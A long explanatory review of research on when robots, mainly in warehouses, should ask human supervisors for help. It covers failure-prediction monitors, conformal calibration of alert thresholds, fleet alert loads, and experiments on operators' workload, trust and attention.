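An extra request can also make the supervisor's other answers worse, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose ten requests an hour each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury. If additional tote requests raise m by one percentage point, the expected cost of injuries rises by $20 an hour. Asking about a tote that is certain to jam saves only $18, before subtracting the cost of the request. Dropping the tote requests therefore improves safety as well as saving time.

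### Risk and novelty

Risk depends on p and C, while novelty affects how much evidence the robot has for estimating p. An unlabelled drum leaking onto the floor is both novel and dangerous, but situations are often only one or the other. If robots asked for help based on novelty alone, they would ask about harmless new floor tape but not about a picker on a ladder, which is dangerous but familiar.

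Robot arms show the same mismatch. *EqC* (2026) notes that robots can succeed in unfamiliar scenes and often fail in familiar ones, for example when an object slips or something blocks the camera. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore looks for persistently unfamiliar observations combined with uncertainty about what to do next. This would reduce needless requests for help, but a robot confidently approaching a ladder might show neither sign.

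Novelty is a good reason to be cautious about p. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with a pessimistic estimate of the AI model's accuracy and asks experts less often as their answers accumulate. An optimistic estimate could be hard to correct, because the model gets no feedback on questions it answers alone. To get that feedback in the warehouse, the supervisor could review a random sample of cases that robots handled without asking.

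The average outcome can also be a poor guide to which cases deserve attention. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) makes this point about choosing online posts for human review. For a warehouse example, suppose one shortcut is equally likely to save or lose $1, while another saves $5 nine times in ten and loses $40 one time in ten. The second has the better average, a gain of 50 cents compared with zero. But a supervisor who could spot the bad cases would prevent an average loss of $4 per request on the second shortcut and only 50 cents on the first.

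### From proceeding to sending a person

A warehouse could use five responses:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Familiar case, p below the threshold | Driving along an empty aisle |
| Proceed and log | New case in which any harm would be cheap | Crossing new floor tape |
| Ask while working | p above the threshold, but the harm is minutes away | The packing station ahead looks full |
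| Stop and ask | The next move could do serious harm or is in a safety-critical class | Entering a closed aisle |
| Send a person | A picture cannot settle the question, or the job needs hands | A drum is leaking |

A robot that keeps working while it asks avoids most of the cost of delay. If delay accounts for half of the $2, the tote threshold falls from 11 per cent to under 6 per cent, so the robot can ask earlier about problems further ahead. Sending a person costs the most and creates a new risk, since a technician approaching the drum may breathe in fumes. The supervisor should clear the area and tell the technician what is still unknown.

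### Who may lower a task's class

Sidaoui and colleagues suggest deciding which tasks need supervision by running the robot without help and comparing the results with what the designer expected. They note that some tasks go better without human involvement. For dangerous tasks, this trial should take place in simulation or on an empty floor.

After that, the supervisor on shift should be able to move a task into a stricter class at once. Only someone who doesn't benefit from a shorter queue, such as the engineer responsible for the site's risk assessment, should be able to relax a class, and they should consult the pickers and technicians first. The robot's software should not be able to relax its own restrictions.

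For totes, a few dozen logged cases without a jam would be enough. Safety-critical classes need many more, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts only tests of the same software version. A monthly update could reset the count long before it reached 270,000. The engineer should also check how thoroughly the site looked for harm, because a log without injuries is weak evidence of safety if nobody reports near misses.

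Specialists disagree about how well software reliability can be quantified. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that science can support only "relatively modest" claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least some cases, and that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Safety Case Templates* describes a cautious statistical method that needs fewer tests when strong evidence of reliability already exists.

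*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes building up evidence in stages. A new aircraft type first needs enough evidence to justify flying a small fleet for perhaps six months. If there are no failures in that time, the record helps to justify a larger fleet. A warehouse could start with two robots in one aisle and keep the old speed limits, because the people there would bear the risk of the trial. A fence would often be better evidence of safety than a staged trial, since it keeps pickers away from the robot however badly the software estimates p.

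### How asking affects trust

A robot's requests and failures also influence how often the supervisor steps in without being asked. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied this with a simulated robot collecting objects from grocery shelves. Without help, the robot succeeded in 97 per cent of easy attempts and 75 per cent of hard ones, in which obstacles were in the way. It could ask the supervisor to steer its arm, and the supervisor could interrupt any attempt.

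The researchers used the choices of 33 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. In hard tasks, supervisors let the robot proceed 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. Failure in an easy task damaged trust more than failure in a hard one. In hard tasks, the robot restored low trust with a probability of 0.64 by succeeding and 0.13 by asking for help. The standard error of the second figure was 0.17, so there is little evidence that asking for help repairs trust.

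The best policy under this model was never to ask in easy tasks, and to ask in hard ones unless the probability of high trust exceeded about 0.73. Success earned 3 points, failure lost 4, asking earned 1 and an interrupted attempt earned nothing. Hard attempts averaged 1.25 points if uninterrupted. Allowing for interruptions, they averaged about 1.2 points when trust was high and 0.5 when it was low. The expected score from an attempt therefore equals the 1 point for asking when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. Avoiding interruptions in the current task is enough to explain this policy, even if asking did nothing to rebuild trust.

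In a second experiment, with usable data from 18 people, this policy scored a median of 84 points, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. The experiment did not include a robot that asked for help in every hard task, so tracking trust may add little beyond asking whenever a task is hard.

The policy would be dangerous for safety-critical actions because the robot would stop asking when the supervisor's trust is high, which is when the supervisor is least likely to interrupt a mistake. Trust could reasonably affect requests about totes, but the safety classes should stay fixed. A robot also does not need to ask often to keep a supervisor's trust. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between their two request methods, although one produced over a third fewer requests.

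### When control should return to the robot

After a single obstacle, the robot can resume as soon as the supervisor has dealt with it. In the outdoor experiment, the robot drove to the point the participant had marked and then continued on its own. Resuming immediately is riskier after several failures in a row.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a person who can take over from an AI agent during a long task such as programming. In their model, each error raises the expected rate of further errors, and the effect fades with time. In records of coding sessions and other test tasks, a model that included this effect predicted later errors better than one that didn't.

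They then trained a control policy in simulation. It became more likely to hand control to the person after a cluster of errors, and to hand it back as the errors' effect faded. A task that began under AI control spent about 1 per cent of its time under human control when each error had half the baseline effect on later ones, 46 per cent at the baseline, and 74 per cent at one and a half times the baseline. A penalty for each handover discouraged frequent switching.

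The policy scored better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout, but the simulation assumed that human checking makes errors less likely to spread and that the supervisor learns of every error immediately. The policy set only how likely a handover was at any moment, so Yan and colleagues exclude emergency stops.

A warehouse could apply the same idea with two limits. Suppose robot 17 normally fails 0.1 times an hour, and each failure adds 0.3 to the expected rate, an effect that halves every 30 minutes. Three failures in quick succession would raise the rate to about 1.0. If the site requires approval for all the robot's decisions when the rate rises above 0.8, and lifts the requirement when it falls below 0.2, the robot would need approval for about 95 minutes, provided it had no more failures. The gap between the limits prevents control from switching back and forth.

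This suits temporary causes such as a crowded aisle. A worn wheel will still be worn after 95 minutes, and a robot that needs approval for every decision may have had few chances to fail in that time. A robot with a worn wheel should therefore stay under approval until a technician has replaced the wheel and tested it.

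## Experiments with robots that detect trouble and ask for help

Every rule for when a robot should ask for help depends on an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail, which the robot has to produce while it works. Early experiments focused on the related problem of which robot a busy person should help first. Much of the work since 2025 has tested monitors, which are programs that run alongside a robot's control software and raise an alert when a task seems to be going wrong.

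### Choosing which robot to help

Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained software to imitate an operator's own choices. The operator first looks after four robots, and the software records which one the operator takes over at each moment. It then learns to give each robot a score, s, on the assumption that the operator picks robot i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

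If the four scores were 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator would pick the first robot about 61 per cent of the time and the second 22 per cent. Because each score depends only on that robot's own situation, the software can score a larger fleet in the same way.

With 12 robots in a video-game maze, the software agreed with a simulated operator's true preference 79 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that any robot the operator left alone did not need help, agreed 32 per cent of the time. That assumption is wrong when two robots are in trouble at once. For example, a warehouse supervisor who attends to a robot blocking a fire exit may also want to help one stuck in aisle 4. Twelve people also managed 12 simulated robots each, and did significantly better when the software chose which robot to help. Such software can at best match the person it imitates, so if that person tended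 to neglect one corner of the site, the software would too.

ThriftyDAgger (2021) had the robot ask for help when a situation was novel or when it estimated a low chance of finishing the task. The method set both thresholds to fit a chosen budget of human time. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a real arm threading a cable. They also had ten people supervise three simulated robots while doing another task.

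*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to many robots sharing a few people. Software gives each robot a priority and sends the next free person to the robot with the highest priority. Each intervention has a minimum length, which stops people from switching back and forth. The paper's proposed version puts stuck robots first, then robots whose control software is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck.

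Experiments on the new ranking used 100 simulated robots, and four real arms that pushed blocks while two people helped over the internet. The main measure was "return on human effort", roughly the fleet's total task score divided by the time people spent helping. The new ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

That measure suits robots that work in separate areas and lose only time when they fail. Under the ranking, stuck robots sit idle at first so that people can teach the others. On a shared warehouse floor, where a stuck robot may block an exit, robots should be ranked first by the danger they pose.

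KnowNo (2023) dealt with a different source of doubt, ambiguous instructions. A language model lists possible next steps, and a statistical test removes the implausible ones. If one step remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks for help. For example, a robot told to "put the box on the cart" would ask which cart if there were two. The researchers tested this in simulation and on real robots. The method does not prevent errors in carrying out an instruction the robot has understood, such as dropping the box.

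### From a score to an alert

Most current monitors compute a score many times during a task from the camera images, the robot's planned movements or both. They raise an alert if the score exceeds a threshold.

FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, gives separate scores for novelty and for the robot's uncertainty about what to do next. The novelty score comes from two small neural networks. The first has fixed random settings, and the second is trained to copy the first's outputs on images from successful runs. The second network copies less accurately on unfamiliar images, so a larger gap between the two outputs indicates novelty.

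For the uncertainty score, the control software proposes a batch of possible movements for the same moment. The score stays low if the movements fall into clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and rises if they are scattered. FIPER adds up each score over a short period so that one odd image does not trigger an alert. It alerts only when both totals are too high.

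Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, track object positions to catch mistakes such as a cup put in the wrong place. Their better method measures how far each object strays from its path in successful demonstrations, and whether the objects move relative to one another as they did in those demonstrations. They tested it on recordings of six tasks, including laying a table and sorting waste on a conveyor, and repeated each test with ten random divisions of the demonstrations.

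The method averaged 0.81 on both sets of recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a score separates failing moments from normal ones. The best existing methods in the comparison reached 0.44 and 0.35. The method tracks only the centre of each object, so it would not detect a cup placed upside down. It also excludes liquids, so it could not have helped with the detergent in aisle 9.

Other monitors learn from failures as well as successes. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on runs labelled only by how they ended. Training pushed the monitor's highest score in each failed run above its highest score in each successful one, so it could find the moments that indicated failure without anyone marking them. Each check took a thousandth of a second, while a general-purpose AI model that judged the video took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

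All these scores concern only task failure. An arm could stack every plate correctly while swinging close to someone's head, and the run would still count as a success in the tests. The monitors therefore cannot replace the protective stop or the fixed classes for safety-critical actions.

### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

Many recent monitors set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses a sample of successful runs to limit false alarms. Suppose engineers record 19 runs in which an arm packed a box successfully, and note the highest score in each. The top two of these scores are 0.58 and 0.71. The engineers will accept a false alarm in one in ten successful runs, so they set the threshold at 0.58, the second-highest score.

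If conditions stay the same, the next successful run is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, from below all 19 scores to above them all. Only the top two places are above 0.58, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. In general, with n successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in this place, counting from the lowest:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

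Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Most monitors vary the threshold during the run, because scores naturally rise and fall as a task proceeds.

The 10 per cent is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. With only 19 runs, about one site in 12 would get a threshold that flags more than 20 per cent of successful runs. Small samples also rule out strict limits on false alarms. FIPER's tests on real robots used ten successful runs per task, and with ten runs even a threshold at the highest score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate will average at most 1 in 11. A limit of one in a thousand would require 999 runs.

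Conformal calibration on successful runs does not guarantee any limit on missed failures. If the monitor produced random numbers, the procedure would still hold false alarms to 10 per cent, but the monitor would catch only 10 per cent of failures. Engineers need examples of failures to estimate how many a monitor misses.

The limit must also apply to the whole run. Suppose a threshold flags 1 per cent of normal moments and a run has 100 of them. If the moments were independent, 63 per cent of successful runs would trigger at least one alert. Neighbouring moments are usually similar, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1 per cent.

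The choice of threshold greatly affected FIPER's results. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports tests of FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The researchers caused failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope. With a threshold set separately for each moment, FIPER detected 91 per cent of failures but also flagged 35 per cent of successful runs. The conformal guarantee does not cover that threshold. With a threshold that the guarantee does cover, FIPER detected 72 per cent of failures and flagged 16 per cent of successful runs.

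The researchers aimed for false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent, so 16 per cent was still too high. The altered objects and positions may explain the excess, since the calibration runs did not include them. The researchers also used the same successful runs for training and calibration, which violates the assumptions of the mathematical proof.

### When conditions change

The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If dimmer lighting raised every score in the box-packing example by 0.1, five of the 19 successful runs would exceed the threshold of 0.58. The false-alarm rate would rise from 10 per cent to about 26 per cent without any change in the robot's performance. A change that lowered the scores would make alerts rarer, and more failures would go undetected.

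In *SAFECAST* (2026), Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues tried to prepare a monitor for such changes. They started with SAFE, a 2025 monitor that reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model (control software that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements). They ran the robot again with extra objects in view, different backgrounds and reworded instructions, then added these runs to the training and calibration data.

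Rajaprakash and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only when a monitor catches most failures and most of its alerts are correct. With one model on a real arm, the added runs raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that flagging every run would have scored, because more than half of the runs failed. With another model, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run. They say that the added runs do not restore the formal guarantee. An unfamiliar change could still make the threshold unreliable.

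A monitor can also become less accurate when the robot takes on a new task. Park and colleagues tested monitors on a real robot arm using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs left alone. On cube-handling tasks, a version of SAFE scored 99 per cent on tasks in its training data and 80 per cent on new ones. Their own monitor scored 97 per cent and 91 per cent. A warehouse that starts packing a new product should therefore test its monitor again, even if the robot handles the product well.

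The error rate that engineers set may also be a poor guide to how often the monitors raise alerts. When Rolland and colleagues set the accepted error rate at 5 per cent, their monitors flagged between 0.2 and 3 per cent of normal moments, and at 99 per cent they flagged only 10 to 15 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the setting refers to whole runs and the count to single moments. A manager who wants a certain number of alerts per shift has to measure the alert rate on the site's own robots.

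### How much warning a supervisor gets

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, tried to detect failures before they happen. Their monitor scores both the current camera image and a prediction of how the scene will look after the robot's next planned movements. A high score on either raises an alert. They note that Sirius-Fleet, a 2025 system for groups of robots, also used predictions to guide human intervention.

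To measure the warning time, they had an AI model mark roughly when each failure began in a set of simulated runs. With OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, their alerts came on average 8 per cent of the run's length before the failure, while FIPER's came 49 per cent after it. With a second model, π0, the figures were 4.5 per cent before and 18 per cent after.

Those early alerts still give a person very little time. A failed run lasted 535 steps, so 8 per cent of it is about 43 steps, which would be about two seconds at 20 steps a second. In most tests the prediction covered no more than ten steps, and extending it to 30 made the alerts slightly later.

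Some early alerts may also be unrelated to the coming failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that separates a model's internal signals into named features, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and compared it with a monitor that used all the signals without separating them. On two groups of simulated tasks, 29 to 38 per cent of the alerts from the monitor without separate features came before the failure had begun. On three groups, 7 to 21 per cent of the alerts from a version of the feature-based monitor came that early.

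Ahmed and colleagues count the lower figure as an advantage. They think the early alerts came from differences between runs that existed from the start, not from the failure itself. The usual scoring method hides this because it counts any alert during a run that later fails as a detection, even if the timing was a coincidence. A supervisor who opened one of these early alerts would see a robot working normally and would probably tell it to proceed.

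On a real arm that placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version of the monitor detected 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm. The operator usually stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong, and the monitor's alerts came a median of two seconds before that stop, at roughly the moment of failure. In a second task, stacking cups, the monitor caught every failure involving the second cup but none involving the first. The main versions of the monitor did not clearly beat chance on the real arm, where the failures were few and the recordings short.

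The supervisor in aisle 9 took 90 seconds to open and answer the request. No monitor in these tests gave that much warning, so an alert should make the robot stop or move to its safe fallback at once, before it asks the supervisor for help. Each false alarm would then interrupt the robot's work for a minute or two and take up the supervisor's time.

A clear explanation of the problem could save the supervisor time. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model turn the named features into a short note, such as "the gripper closed too early." The notes identified the right failure in 3 of the 8 stove failures they could check, and in 15 of 48 failures with OpenVLA. A wrong explanation could send the supervisor looking for the wrong problem, so a picture would be safer for now.

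### Failures that robots repair themselves

A monitor can also trigger an automatic repair, so the supervisor hears only about failures the robot cannot fix. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Siemens on a two-armed robot. One arm picked up a reel and handed it to the other, which placed it in a tote. The monitor used only camera images and the written instruction to determine the task's stage and whether it had failed or was complete. After a failure, the system chose from a set of prepared recovery actions.

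In 40 trials, there were 18 failures. The monitor detected 15, and the robot recovered from 13 of those without human help. The robot completed 35 of the 40 trials, and the monitor never started an unnecessary recovery. In a simulated sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, the robot recovered from all 11, and 39 of 40 trials succeeded. Each check took about a fifth of a second.

These are good results from small samples. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the real robot's detection rate runs from about 59 to 96 per cent. By the rule of three, 40 trials without a false alarm are consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 7.5 per cent.

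Of the five failures that remained after automatic recovery, the monitor had detected two and missed three. If the system had called a supervisor after each unsuccessful recovery, it would have reported only the two it detected. Because automatic recovery handles many of the failures that a monitor detects easily, the failures left for people may include a larger share of undetected ones. A supervisor may therefore receive few requests even when many robots are in trouble.

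### How many requests a fleet would send

Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. If a site had 40 equally reliable robots, each attempting 30 jobs an hour, 48 of the 1,200 jobs would fail. If a perfect monitor reported each failure and each report took the supervisor 40 seconds, the supervisor would spend 32 minutes of every hour on reports.

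Real monitors miss some failures and flag some successful jobs. The table applies the detection and false-alarm rates from the tests to the same 1,200 jobs.

| Monitor and test | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Timing of alerts | Alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, threshold set for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way through the time limit | 450 |
| FIPER, threshold set for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% of the way through | 220 |
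| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA in simulation | 83% | 28% | Shortly before the failure | 360 |
| Liu and colleagues, π0 in simulation | 85% | 3% | Shortly before the failure | 80 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, simulation | 99% | 3% | 10 steps after the failure | 80 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, real stove task | 73% | 13% | 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm | 180 |
| Ajith and colleagues, real reels | 83% | 0% | Not reported | 40 |

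The monitors were tested on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. In most of these cases, false alarms would account for most of the supervisor's work. At 40 seconds each, 80 alerts an hour would take 53 minutes to handle, and 450 would take five hours.

False alarms matter more in a working fleet than in the tests because failures are rarer. In the simulation by Ahmed and colleagues in the table, about 30 per cent of attempts failed, so about 93 per cent of alerts would have been right. If 4 per cent of jobs failed and the monitor performed equally well, 58 per cent of alerts would be right. With FIPER's more sensitive threshold, only one alert in ten would be right. People respond less reliably to alerts that are usually wrong.

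If the supervisor should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the site can handle 63 requests an hour. Since 48 of those would be real failures, the robots can raise at most 15 false alarms among 1,152 successful jobs, a rate of 1.3 per cent. Conformal calibration would need at least 76 successful runs to guarantee a rate that low, and a new set of runs after any change in the task or the lighting.

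More reliable robots would help more than a better monitor. If the robots succeeded at 99 per cent of jobs, they would fail 12 times an hour instead of 48, leaving room for 51 false alarms an hour, or 4.3 per cent of successful jobs. At the 87.5 per cent success rate that Ajith and colleagues achieved on the real robot, 150 jobs an hour would fail, creating 100 minutes of work every hour even with a perfect monitor.

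The calculation treats all failures alike. A site could reduce requests by having robots log minor failures and retry the task, as the cost threshold suggests, and call the supervisor only after a second attempt. However, a task-failure score alone does not show which failures are dangerous.

### What the tests leave out

Most of the recent experiments used one robot at a time, often for tabletop tasks. The largest group of physical robots in these studies was the four arms in *Fleet-DAgger*. None of the monitor tests shows what happens when something such as a change in lighting affects a whole fleet at once.

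The trials were also short. Liu and colleagues evaluated their monitor on 40 runs of each real task, and the reel-packing robot made 40 attempts. Tests this short cannot reveal a camera lens slowly collecting dust or a gripper wearing out over several weeks. Both would change the scores and could make the original threshold unsuitable.

Researchers staged many of the failures. In one simulation, Ahmed and colleagues moved and rotated objects until 30 per cent of attempts failed. Ajith and colleagues compared monitors using recordings that included runs in which a person steered the robot into errors. Staging is a sensible way to collect enough failures, but it favours problems researchers can think of. Detection rates on a working site could be lower, particularly for failures nobody anticipated.

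Few of the tests let an alert change what the robot did. Liu and colleagues recorded alerts without stopping the robots, so they could compare several monitors on identical runs but did not test whether stopping would have prevented any failures. The reel-packing trials did test the response to an alert, but that response was automatic.

Almost no supervisors received alerts in these experiments. The early studies included people, but most of the robots were simulated, and each participant in Jiang and colleagues' outdoor experiment supervised only one robot. No monitor in the table sent alerts to someone responsible for several robots. In the stove trials, the operator stopped the arm when they saw it go wrong, and Ahmed and colleagues later worked out when the monitor would have raised an alert.

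## Experiments on operators' workload and attention

Even a perfect monitor would be of little use if the supervisor missed its alerts or responded to them badly. Researchers usually test how well people cope by having volunteers supervise several simulated robots and varying the number of robots, how often they need help or how much they do on their own.

Researchers disagree about how many robots an operator can handle. In their 2024 review, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, of Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, noted that two research teams put the limit at nine, while a third saw performance level off at six. About half of the 35 studies they reviewed varied the number of robots, but few looked for the point at which another robot stopped helping. Some researchers argued that more automation lightens the operator's work and improves results, while others argued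 that it doesn't necessarily improve them. For their 2025 review, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski chose 44 studies from 658 records and condensed the findings into a checklist for designers.

### How researchers measure workload

On the widely used NASA-TLX questionnaire, operators rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, frustration and success. The questionnaire is cheap, but it relies on operators' memory, and two people may score the same experience differently. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski cite evidence that scores on such questionnaires change only slightly when the task changes.

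A secondary task measures how much attention a person has to spare. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo sent people who were directing robots a question about the surroundings every 12 or 13 seconds. Someone who answers fewer questions presumably has less attention to spare, although the questions also add to the workload.

Eye trackers record where a person looks but not whether they understand what they see. Body sensors can track heart rate, breathing and voice without interrupting the operator, but heart rate also rises when someone is frightened or climbs stairs. To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze a simulation and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next.

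Operators' workload ratings and error rates often disagree, partly because operators can stay accurate for a while by trying harder. Their ratings then rise before their errors do, and a sudden burst of requests may overwhelm them. Operators can also feel comfortable while unknowingly missing problems. A site that relies on questionnaires alone would detect the strain but not the missed problems.

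ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a university alliance for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed about 100 papers on supervising several drones. It criticised the field for relying heavily on operators' own ratings. Very few of the experiments measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or lost aircraft.

### Watching more robots

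Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, had 39 novices watch recorded video from four or nine robots driving through a building. Now and then a robot stopped, drove in circles or turned from side to side, and participants had to report it. With four robots, most participants reported more than 70 per cent of the faults, but with nine they reported a smaller share and took longer.

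Each participant completed three two-minute runs: one without interruptions, one interrupted by questions about a faulty robot, and one interrupted by having to copy out a message to a colleague. The researchers compared the effects using an F statistic, the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them. A value near or below 1 indicates no detectable effect. For the share of faults reported, F was 20.2 for the number of robots and 0.2 for the type of interruption.

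The questionnaires gave a different result. Participants reported a higher workload when they had to write messages than when they answered questions about robots, and the lowest workload when nothing interrupted them. With nine robots, the difference in workload between answering questions about robots and not being interrupted could have been due to chance.

The mismatch is partly explained by how Dahiya and colleagues timed responses. If a robot failed while a participant was typing, they measured the response time only from when the participant returned to the monitoring screen. The experiment therefore shows that people resumed watching competently, but not that interruptions are harmless. The time away from the screen matters in the warehouse, where a robot blocking a fire exit keeps blocking it while the supervisor discusses a late truck on the radio.

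In Bogg and Birrell's (2025) *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, 24 people in a simulated control room watched three, five, seven and nine self-driving cars in turn, with 15 minutes at each fleet size. The cars drove around a simulated Coventry. Participants had to spot any that were stuck but didn't fix the problems themselves, instead passing the cars to a separate remote driver. Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven.

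Bogg and Birrell write that people could manage temporary surges to nine cars without a significant drop in performance, but Rogerson (2025), in *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*, a news report on the experiment, says that performance fell considerably at nine. In a group of 24, a drop can be large enough to matter without being statistically significant. The result supports nine cars for short peaks, but not as a normal workload.

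### Sudden changes in fleet size

Fleets can also change size during a shift, for example when ten robots finish charging together. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of a flock of coloured drones, one of which vanished in each clip. They named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16.

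After a small increase in the number of drones, people rated their workload as equal to or lower than when the previous clip had shown the same number. After a small decrease, they rated it as equal or higher. Accuracy showed no clear pattern after these small changes. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in ratings faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

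Hunt and colleagues conclude that small increases let people adjust gradually, small decreases leave them with some of the earlier strain, and large changes force a mental reset. A simpler possible explanation is that people choose a rating close to the one they gave a few seconds earlier, so their ratings lag behind small changes in either direction.

The researchers recommend adding robots gradually and using large changes in the number of robots to "shock" operators out of lingering strain. A warehouse could add robots gradually by releasing them from their chargers two at a time. Large changes make sense only when the fleet is shrinking, because large increases made operators less accurate.

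### When there is too little to do

People also make mistakes when they have too little to do. In the Coventry simulation, each car met a situation designed to prompt a call for help about once every ten minutes. Someone watching three cars therefore saw one about every three minutes, compared with every 67 seconds for someone watching nine. With three cars, participants tended to micromanage and often called the remote driver to a car that didn't need help.

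Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that the longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions involved cars picking up or dropping off passengers. Those stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and nothing on the screen showed whether the passengers had finished.

Bogg and Birrell attribute the interventions to a general preference for action and to the discomfort of an unfinished task, but they did not test either explanation. Uncertainty alone may explain the behaviour. One participant reported that, as time passed without news, they began to doubt whether a stop was deliberate. A long stop is better evidence of a fault than a short one, so the participants were partly right to respond to it. A progress message such as "two boxes left to load" would address that doubt.

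Boredom can also have the opposite effect and make people stop noticing problems. The classic evidence for this vigilance decrement is Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. They began to miss more jumps within the first half hour. Most of the fleet experiments used runs of 20 minutes or less, so they could hardly have detected such a decline.

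### Over-reliance and regaining awareness

Over-reliance means trusting automation without checking it enough. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), using a flight simulation in which people did two tasks by hand while automation handled a third. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable were much worse at spotting its failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. When participants had only the automated task to watch, they detected failures well.

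This result matters because a supervisor who also has to answer a radio and direct technicians has good reason to leave dependable robots alone, and will therefore be slow to notice when one becomes unreliable. The result is also consistent with the battlefield experiment in which bad advice did more damage when the aid was usually right.

Participants in Coventry followed the cars' messages closely. They helped 92 per cent of the time when a car asked for help and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. A supervisor who follows messages this closely will probably also follow a wrong one, which is another reason to show the picture before the robot's proposal.

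After a quiet period, a supervisor also needs time to regain situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris demonstrated the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), in which people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. People who had made more of the decisions themselves kept better awareness than those who had mainly watched.

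Rogerson reports that people who were already watching the screens in the Coventry experiment took an average of 13 seconds to respond. A warehouse supervisor returning from a radio call would also have to find out which aisles are closed and where the pickers are. The first request after a quiet hour may therefore take longer than the 40 seconds assumed in the queue calculations. Showing nearby workers and recent closures beside the robot's request could shorten that time.

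### Where operators look

In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 novices as they watched recordings of two robots for eight minutes. The robots worked in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person. The novices saw three video views for each robot, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper.

For each activity, the researchers compared the share of glances it drew away from the other robot with the share of time it took up. A score above 1 meant the activity drew more glances than its duration would predict. Precise arm movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. One participant reported feeling bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to find a new object.

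If supervisors behave similarly in a warehouse, they will tend to watch a robot lifting a box and overlook one stalled in front of an emergency exit. Software should therefore flag robots that have been still for too long. However, Zhou and colleagues had no standard for where participants should have looked. Watching an arm handle a glass may be sensible, since more can go wrong there than with a parked robot.

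People also differed in what caught their attention. Agreement among the 12 participants on which actions attracted their gaze was 0.24, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), but it was between 0.54 and 0.70 within each group of four who watched the same kind of scene. Zhou and colleagues want to adapt robots' behaviour to each operator's habits, but their experiment can't show that such habits are stable. Every participant saw a different pair of recordings and had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where they looked.

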